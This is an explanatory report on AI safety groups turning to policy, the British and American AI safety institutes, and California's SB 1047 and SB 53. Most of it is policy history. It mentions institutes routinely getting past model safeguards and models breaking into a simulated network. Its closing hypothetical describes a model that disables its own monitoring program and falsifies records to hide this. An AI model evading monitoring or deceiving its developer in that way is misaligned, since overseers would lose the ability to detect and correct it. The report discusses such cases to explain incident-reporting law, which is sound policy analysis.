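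The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says its purpose is to advance policies that keep the United States ahead in AI and protect it from AI-related threats to national security. It brings together lawmakers, business leaders, security experts and engineers. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former Capitol Hill chief of staff who, according to CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*, helped shape the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. All of this reads more like a pitch to members of Congress who worry about China than the work of people who had just lost faith in company boards.

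CAIS also had an ordinary reason to set up the Action Fund, because a 501(c)(3) can do only limited lobbying. After its statement brought extinction risk to politicians' attention, CAIS probably wanted to suggest what they should do about it. Without budgets for both organizations, nobody can tell whether CAIS cut other spending to pay for the Action Fund.

Encode, by contrast, has tried to influence legislation since it began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a student-led campaign against biased algorithms. By 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047, it had shifted its focus from harms caused by existing software to the dangers of the most capable models. It has since worked on SB 53, a later California law on frontier AI, and on New York's RAISE Act, and it has opposed federal pre-emption of state rules.

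Encode says one of its lawyers, Nathan Calvin, was a central figure behind SB 53. He previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and for the Senate Judiciary Committee. As his career illustrates, an advocacy group can grow by hiring from other advocacy groups and from Congress, so its growth does not necessarily mean that anyone left work on companies.

Calvin also led Encode's scrutiny of OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. The dispute was about nonprofit control, the arrangement that had supposedly been discredited in November 2023. Encode had no history of working inside companies, but it became more involved in OpenAI's governance, defending a charter while also working to pass laws on frontier AI.

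### METR and the consent of companies

METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, does not fit the claimed shift. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, the charity founded by Paul Christiano. The team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In September 2023, two months before the fight over OpenAI's board, it announced that it would become an independent organization, so that fight did not prompt the separation. It took the name METR in December.

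METR is a private charity and cannot legally compel a company to cooperate. It can test a released model as any customer can, but it needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, without its usual safeguards, or with access to the company's internal records. The company can refuse, or allow too little time for meaningful results. METR therefore depends on companies' goodwill more than a board director does, because a director has a vote and a right to see the records.

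METR relies on companies for access to the models it tests, so it has a reason to keep good relations with them, even as governments take more interest in its findings. Its president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026, alongside Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, another testing organization. METR can tell senators something new largely because of its access. If it pressed for rules that the companies hated, it might lose some of that access, although a law guaranteeing it would remove the problem.

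### The four decisions side by side

| Organization | Date of decision | Stated reason | Staff or budget moved | Board fight mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | During 2023; announced in October 2023 and explained in January 2024 | Slow progress on alignment; more receptive public and policymakers | New communications and governance teams; much less alignment research | No |
| Center for AI Safety | Unclear; lobbying arm in place by September 2024 | Unclear; the arm's declared aims are US leadership and national security | Separate 501(c)(4) under a former congressional chief of staff | Not in the Action Fund's description of its aims |
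| Encode | Unclear; working on frontier AI by 2024 | Unclear | At least one lawyer from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Unclear |
| METR | No turn to policy; independence announced in September 2023 | – | Testing remained its main work | – |

Only MIRI's row is complete enough to test the claim properly, and it is evidence against the claim. The dates for CAIS and Encode fit either a reaction to the board fight or an earlier decision.

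### How far to trust the announcements

Organizations that depend on donations write their announcements partly for donors, so a charity might emphasize that governments are finally listening and say little about the failure of its last plan. MIRI does appeal to its donors, and in June 2026 it thanked them for gifts that would allow "bigger, bolder plans". But it also publicly admitted that years of its own research had failed. Because that admission doesn't flatter MIRI, it makes the rest of its explanation more credible.

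MIRI's silence about the board fight is also more informative than METR's or CAIS's. METR needs companies to share their models, and CAIS had obtained the signatures of their chief executives, so either might have avoided commenting on a dispute that Altman had won. MIRI had much less to lose, because it was already telling governments to shut down the work on which OpenAI's business depends. If the board fight had been one of its reasons for turning to policy work, MIRI would have had a strong rhetorical motive to say so.

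Late announcements cause a different error by making decisions seem more recent than they were. MIRI began changing its leadership in February 2023 and admitted in October that it was "somewhat overdue" to tell the public. Its strategy update followed in January 2024, about six weeks after Altman's return. A researcher who dated the decision by that update would wrongly place it after the board fight.

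MIRI's later accounts have made this mistake easier. In January 2024 it wrote that it had shifted its strategy "in 2023". Barnett and Scher put the start in mid-2023 and the announcement in early 2024. By June 2026 MIRI's newsletter was referring to "our strategy pivot in 2024". Its writers were probably using the year of the announcement as shorthand. But someone who read only the latest version would conclude that MIRI turned to policy after OpenAI's board had failed, and might wrongly assume that the board's failure was the reason.

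The choice of organizations also biases the result. MIRI, CAIS and Encode are easy to find because they still work on policy and publish their plans. The Center for AI Policy, which MIRI was advising in 2023, ran out of money two years later. Other groups may have considered a move to Washington after the board fight and decided against it, but few charities announce that they will carry on as before. Four organizations cannot show how common the turn to policy was, and a list of groups now known for policy work makes it look more common than it was. Lobbying registrations, job advertisements and tax returns from the second half of 2023 would give a fairer count because they also cover organizations that later closed or changed their minds.

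## Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government created in April 2023 to build a team of officials who could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June (Markson, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'*). On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a more permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

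Britain's institute opened on 2 November, during the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that AI "poses significant risks", according to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had announced an American institute in a speech on 1 November.

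The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST (2023) described the institute as part of its response to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. Malo Bourgon of MIRI criticized that order's test-reporting rule in his Senate statement. On 17 November, the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, officials held a workshop for the new institute in Washington. In its opening remarks, NIST credited the order with helping to launch the work.

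The board fight therefore cannot have caused either government to set up its institute. British ministers pointed instead to the release of ChatGPT, which they called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

The dates also make later career moves harder to interpret, because from November 2023 safety researchers who wanted to work in government could apply to two new institutes, regardless of their views on company boards.

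### Two trustees leave Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints part of the company's board, so its trustees hold governance seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Two of the first five trustees left within about five months of the board fight, and both did policy work. On dates alone, they look like strong examples of the supposed shift from board seats to government regulation.

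Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023, weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. He already ran RAND when he became a trustee, so he wasn't leaving for a new job. The reason is plausible, because officials might discount RAND's advice on AI if its head also helped choose an AI company's directors.

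Paul Christiano gave up his role in appointing Anthropic's directors in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the American institute. He could hardly have kept both roles, because the institute is a government body that tests Anthropic's models. He was already interested in testing, since the charity he founded had started the team that became METR.

Both explanations come from Anthropic, which had reason to describe the departures politely, and either man may have had private doubts about the trust. But Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, which suggests that he had not lost faith in boards in general, unless he changed his mind after 2023.

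The two departures suggest another way that the growth of government work can empty governance seats. People who advise or work for the government on AI have to avoid conflicts of interest, so they may have to give up their positions at companies even if they think those positions are worthwhile. Few experts are qualified for both kinds of work. A funder might mistake the vacancies for a judgment on company governance when they resulted only from the conflict-of-interest rules.

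The British institute also attracted technical staff despite paying less than the companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It began recruiting before the board fight. By its launch on 2 November 2023, officials had spent four months building the first team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites both appointments as examples of the institute's close links to the rest of government.

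### How an institute gets influence

Neither institute is a regulator. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the British institute would not make government policy either. It would study misuse of AI, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and the danger of losing control of them.

To test a model, the institute first needs a company to share it, preferably before release. Its staff then look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in the safeguards, and they tell the company what they find so that it can fix the problems before customers get the model. The British institute reported that it had begun such tests after almost eight months of operation, counting its time as a taskforce. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. By 2026 it was also examining unreleased models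 from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

All these arrangements are voluntary. A company may agree because it wants free expert help, because its own staff lack knowledge of weapons or espionage, or because refusing would look bad. An institute with better scientists has more to offer companies, which partly makes up for its lack of legal power.

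Some evidence suggests that the testing helps. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found. They list none from the American institute. Companies decide what to put in these documents, so the lists may be incomplete, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

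In December 2025 the British institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. Its staff needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of some earlier models, but several hours for a later generation. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Not all of the improvement is due to the institute, because companies also test their own models and would have strengthened many safeguards anyway.

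An institute can also influence ministers. On 29 November 2026, the British institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

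### What a published test can add

On 1 December 2026 the British institute announced the results of its hardest hacking test so far. It had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defenses. Unlike its earlier tests, this one had no planted route for an attacker to find. The institute expected the network to hold out against every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

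Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's reasons for caution. The institute had tested the models with their safeguards disabled. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A configuration mistake had also given the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security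 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

An OpenAI director could not have published such results or arranged for a competitor's unreleased model to be given the same test. The British institute had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an easier hacking test in April, so it could tell the public that AI's abilities had advanced quickly since then. The NCSC published advice alongside the results, telling organizations to take offline any old systems they could not protect and to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

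The public also has more reason to trust these results than an announcement from OpenAI, which profits if its models seem either safe or impressively capable. But the institute, like METR, depends on the company's goodwill, because OpenAI presumably had to provide the versions without safeguards.

### Britain's access to American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report based on two anonymous sources. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute wrote that month, in a passage quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had told it no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

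It is unclear how much access Britain lost. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss, as The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the companies to retain access, including at a meeting of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations. He announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

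Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the British institute still could not compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill. The institute has never had the right to block a release, whereas OpenAI's old board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, even though others reversed that decision.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name emphasized threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, but the change gave the institute no power over companies. The institute continued to work on loss of control, which was the main subject of its warning to Burnham in 2026.

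Britain also has no general AI law that could supply the missing powers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September 2026 that a bill expected since 2024 had never appeared. In October Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but the request was not binding. The government was considering rules on reporting serious incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the reporting rules might apply only to operators of essential services that an AI system had harmed, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

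The measures in Burnham's response to the institute's letter were also voluntary. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. That might eventually lead to binding rules, but at the end of 2026 a frontier developer could still decline a British test and release its model.

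### The American institute under Trump

In his first week back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI directives, including the order that had led to the institute. The institute survived, but on 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and said the center would evaluate AI systems and promote American innovation. Its tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for abilities that threaten national security, and assessing foreign models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

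The center's daily work changed less than its new name suggested. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the center permanent, said it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Transformer reported that Christiano was still the center's head of AI safety in mid-2026 and described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

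CAISI's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had discovered his past work at Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him but resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge temporarily. Experience at a frontier developer makes safety researchers better at government safety work, but Burns's removal shows that it can also count against them if the administration dislikes the company.

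The center is also small, with $10 million in funding in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer put the year's total nearer $15 million because it counted half of a two-year loan from another government fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the British institute has about eight times the center's regular allocation, while Transformer said it has almost six times the center's total funding. These comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

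In 2026 the center also lost much of its ability to inform the public. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking about this in August, but the center had not resumed publication by early November. Its scientists could continue testing, but, like company directors, they could not tell the public if they found something alarming.

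### Blocking a model without the safety institute

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Neither a lone board director nor the British institute could intervene this strongly.

But the center had little to do with them. Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. Neither the federal government nor the companies had to follow the center's advice. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication may favor a stronger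 institute, but other news organizations also reported later in the year that the center's position was weak.

This episode weakens a simple argument for pursuing AI safety through government instead of company boards, which is that governments can enforce safety decisions when directors cannot. Government leaders can enforce such decisions if they want to, but they may act for reasons that have little to do with safety tests. According to Financial Express, the restrictions on Anthropic followed a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. A safety organization that helps an institute produce better evidence therefore also needs someone with the authority to act on that evidence.

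By October the administration had given the center its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI in a 29 September executive order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention, according to ABC News. Both could happen, since advisers closer to a president usually have less freedom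 to contradict him in public.

Some members of Congress want to protect the center by law. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced Obernolte's bill to make it permanent and authorize $20 million a year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and FedScoop reported. Obernolte thought the center would eventually need about $100 million. The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the center but would leave its functions largely unchanged. It also calls for a study of whether the center needs more authority and a different home in the government.

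A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have the center license independent auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

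## California's safety bills and the laws modelled on them

In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an outline of a safety law for advanced AI. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* traces how that outline became the full bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about such risks.

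### Whether the board fight shaped the bill

The board fight came after the plan for a California safety law but before the detailed bill, so the fight could still have affected the bill's contents or its supporters' arguments. The analyses that committee staff write before a vote are a good record of those arguments.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, relied on the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, both from spring 2023. It also cited voluntary promises that seven AI companies had made to the White House that July, to show that the bill asked for much the same safeguards. Its case for the bill quoted Altman's testimony to the US Senate that testing before release was vital, but did not mention that his board had dismissed him less than five months earlier.

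*SB 1047* (2024), written in June by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, comes much closer to the lesson people drew from OpenAI. It opens with a letter that current and former AI company employees had just published. They wrote that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. They very probably had the board fight in mind, since the committee described them as current and former OpenAI employees and OpenAI had the best-known structure of this kind. The letter gave legislators another argument for the bill, which the state Senate had already passed by 32 votes to 1 in May.

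OpenAI's contracts had a more direct effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said she helped add whistleblower protections because people in the industry felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The bill's April version already protected employees who reported violations to the state attorney general, so she probably meant the broader protections added later.

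CalMatters' *SB 1047* lists more than two hours of hearings and debates, during which speakers may have raised the board fight.

Outside groups can sponsor a bill in California, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action was mainly worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power that smaller AI companies need. Early versions of the bill had rules on fair pricing for that reason, along with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Action Fund was already a sponsor at the April hearing, so the Center for AI Safety must have set up this lobbying arm no later than five months after the board fight.

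### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The largest models in spring 2024 had probably used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. GPT-4 Turbo, the subject of the most specific safety allegation in the OpenAI dispute, would almost certainly have been exempt.

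The bill also set out who is responsible when one company retrains another's model, which AI developers call fine-tuning. The second company became responsible only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer remained responsible. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much retraining by someone else. It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, whereas leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion. A small amount of retraining, far below the limit, might therefore make a safe model dangerous.

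Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe tests for "critical harm" and the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or acts by a model under little human supervision that would be crimes if a person committed them.

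The strongest clause banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. It also banned companies from using such a model internally, except for training, testing and legal compliance. The ban on internal use would have become more important by 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models.

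Each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and show the auditor unredacted documents. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general. Companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

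The attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to order a company to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

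SB 1047 did not require a license, so it was weaker than the system Altman had proposed to Congress in 2023. The developer would have been the first to judge whether its model was safe, and its signed statement would not have been due until 30 days after release. To prevent a release, the attorney general would have had to learn of the danger beforehand, perhaps from an auditor or an employee, and convince a judge.

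A court order would have been slower than a vote by OpenAI's directors, but harder to undo. Employees could not have cancelled it by threatening to resign. If they had moved to Microsoft and trained a similar model there, Microsoft would have had the same duties, at least for models it offered in California.

The bill would also have helped directors by requiring companies to give employees an anonymous way to report safety problems, and to share those reports at least quarterly with any officers and directors not implicated in them. OpenAI's directors had instead relied heavily on one colleague's memo.

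### How the bill changed

The first versions of SB 1047 were stricter on paper. The April 2024 version would have required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Developers who could would have had to swear to this under penalty of perjury. The others would have had to put safeguards in place, and could not have begun training if an unreasonable risk remained.

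A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the certificate procedure a "perpetual catch-22", because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Senate committee replied that a company could still train a model without the certificate, as long as it used the safeguards. The Assembly committee agreed with the critics that the procedure made little sense. In June it removed the certificate and applied the main duties to all models covered by the bill, rather than exempting more of them.

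The Assembly committee also found that the bill told developers only to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. After consulting a dictionary, it concluded that a company might comply by trying its best not to release one. Its amendment made the ban explicit and required outside audits starting in 2028. The final bill moved that date up to 2026.

Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and change, feared they would have to build in a way to shut down copies on other people's computers. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

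On 15 August Wiener made further changes on industry advice. He removed the penalty of perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed companies' reports and accredited auditors. Earlier drafts had required safety plans that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. The final bill instead required companies to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in accident law that a company can meet even if harm later occurs.

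The Assembly approved the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

### Support and opposition

Many AI safety groups supported SB 1047. The April list of supporters includes the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and Redwood Research. FAR.AI and Redwood continued their technical research, so an organization's support for the bill is not evidence that it had changed its strategy. The Future of Life Institute wanted a tougher bill. It thought the $500 million damage threshold was far too high, and it asked for independent audits because companies "should not be grading their own homework".

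Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill, and Hinton said that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed it in September. This shows that some staff were willing to accept outside control of their employers, though far more people had demanded Altman's return at OpenAI alone.

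AI companies disagreed about the bill. Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that Meta shared Wiener's goals but feared the bill would harm innovation, particularly in open-source AI. Anthropic was open to supporting the bill if Wiener amended it. After the August changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

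OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the issue belonged to Congress. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do the tests the bill required. A company can sincerely want one national law instead of many state laws and also find it convenient to support a law it does not expect to pass.

Trade associations made a wider range of objections. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition wanted the state to regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and to wait for the federal safety institute to finish its standards. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would force companies to write "speculative fiction" about machines out of control. In response, the Senate committee pointed out that the heads of leading AI companies had themselves signed a warning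 about extinction. The Chamber of Progress also predicted that the rules would protect the largest companies from new competitors, but Wiener argued that startups would have no new duties unless they trained the very largest models.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also thought it imposed strict rules on even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

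The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued much the same in April, when it called the definition of a covered model both too broad and too narrow. This was probably not the decisive problem, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it applies most of its requirements only to companies with large revenues. The two bills differ more in how much they require of those companies.

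### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose a framework for regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's blueprint favored gathering evidence and standardizing disclosure over prescriptive controls, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

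Wiener's new bill followed that advice. In July 2025, after the Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, the bill's official subject was still CalCompute and whistleblowers. Amendments on 5 September gave it its final name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

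SB 53 imposes four main duties on developers, as summarized in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office. The framework describes the company's danger thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and use of outside assessors, and the company must review it every year. The report on each model covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. The largest companies must also include a summary of their risk assessments.

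| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations, with no cost test |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Any developer of such a model, but most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
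| Safety plan | Written before training; redacted copy published | Published; the company must follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Company had to be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Use inside the company | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Confidential summaries of the risk to the state |
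| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; within 24 hours to an authority if there is imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Court orders | Attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation | No equivalent power over a model |
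| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Mainly employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Had to identify large customers and be able to stop their work | No duties |

To get a law passed, supporters gave up nearly everything in SB 1047 that could have stopped a company. They also lost the mandatory audits, which would have let the state check whether a company's own account was accurate.

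SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises not to release a model that passes a certain danger level and then releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Before 2026, breaking such a promise might have led only to some embarrassment. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

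SB 53 also kept the rule about reporting safety concerns to directors. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous channel for raising these concerns and share what they receive with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused. Board members therefore get some of the information that OpenAI's directors lacked, without relying on the chief executive to pass it on.

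### What happens after an incident

Suppose an invented company, Marlow AI, earns $2 billion a year. Its staff write software with a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. On 2 March 2026 its engineers discover that the model has been switching off a program that monitors it and altering the records to hide this. The model did this during ordinary work, not during a test.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: an injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, an injury or death after the developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Marlow's case fits the fourth kind, though its lawyers could dispute whether the behavior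 showed such an increase in risk.

If Marlow accepts that the incident qualifies, it has until 17 March to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was connected with the company's internal use of the model. Marlow would answer yes to the last. If the model had also interfered with equipment at a hospital and put patients in imminent danger, Marlow would have had 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

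The public would not see Marlow's report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services could not order Marlow to stop using the model. If Marlow didn't report at all, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which the company earns in a little over four hours.

SB 1047 would have required Marlow to report the incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, by 5 March. This requirement would have covered any unrequested behavior by the model that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not the model had deceived anyone. If the model posed an unreasonable risk, the attorney general could also have asked a court to stop Marlow from using it.

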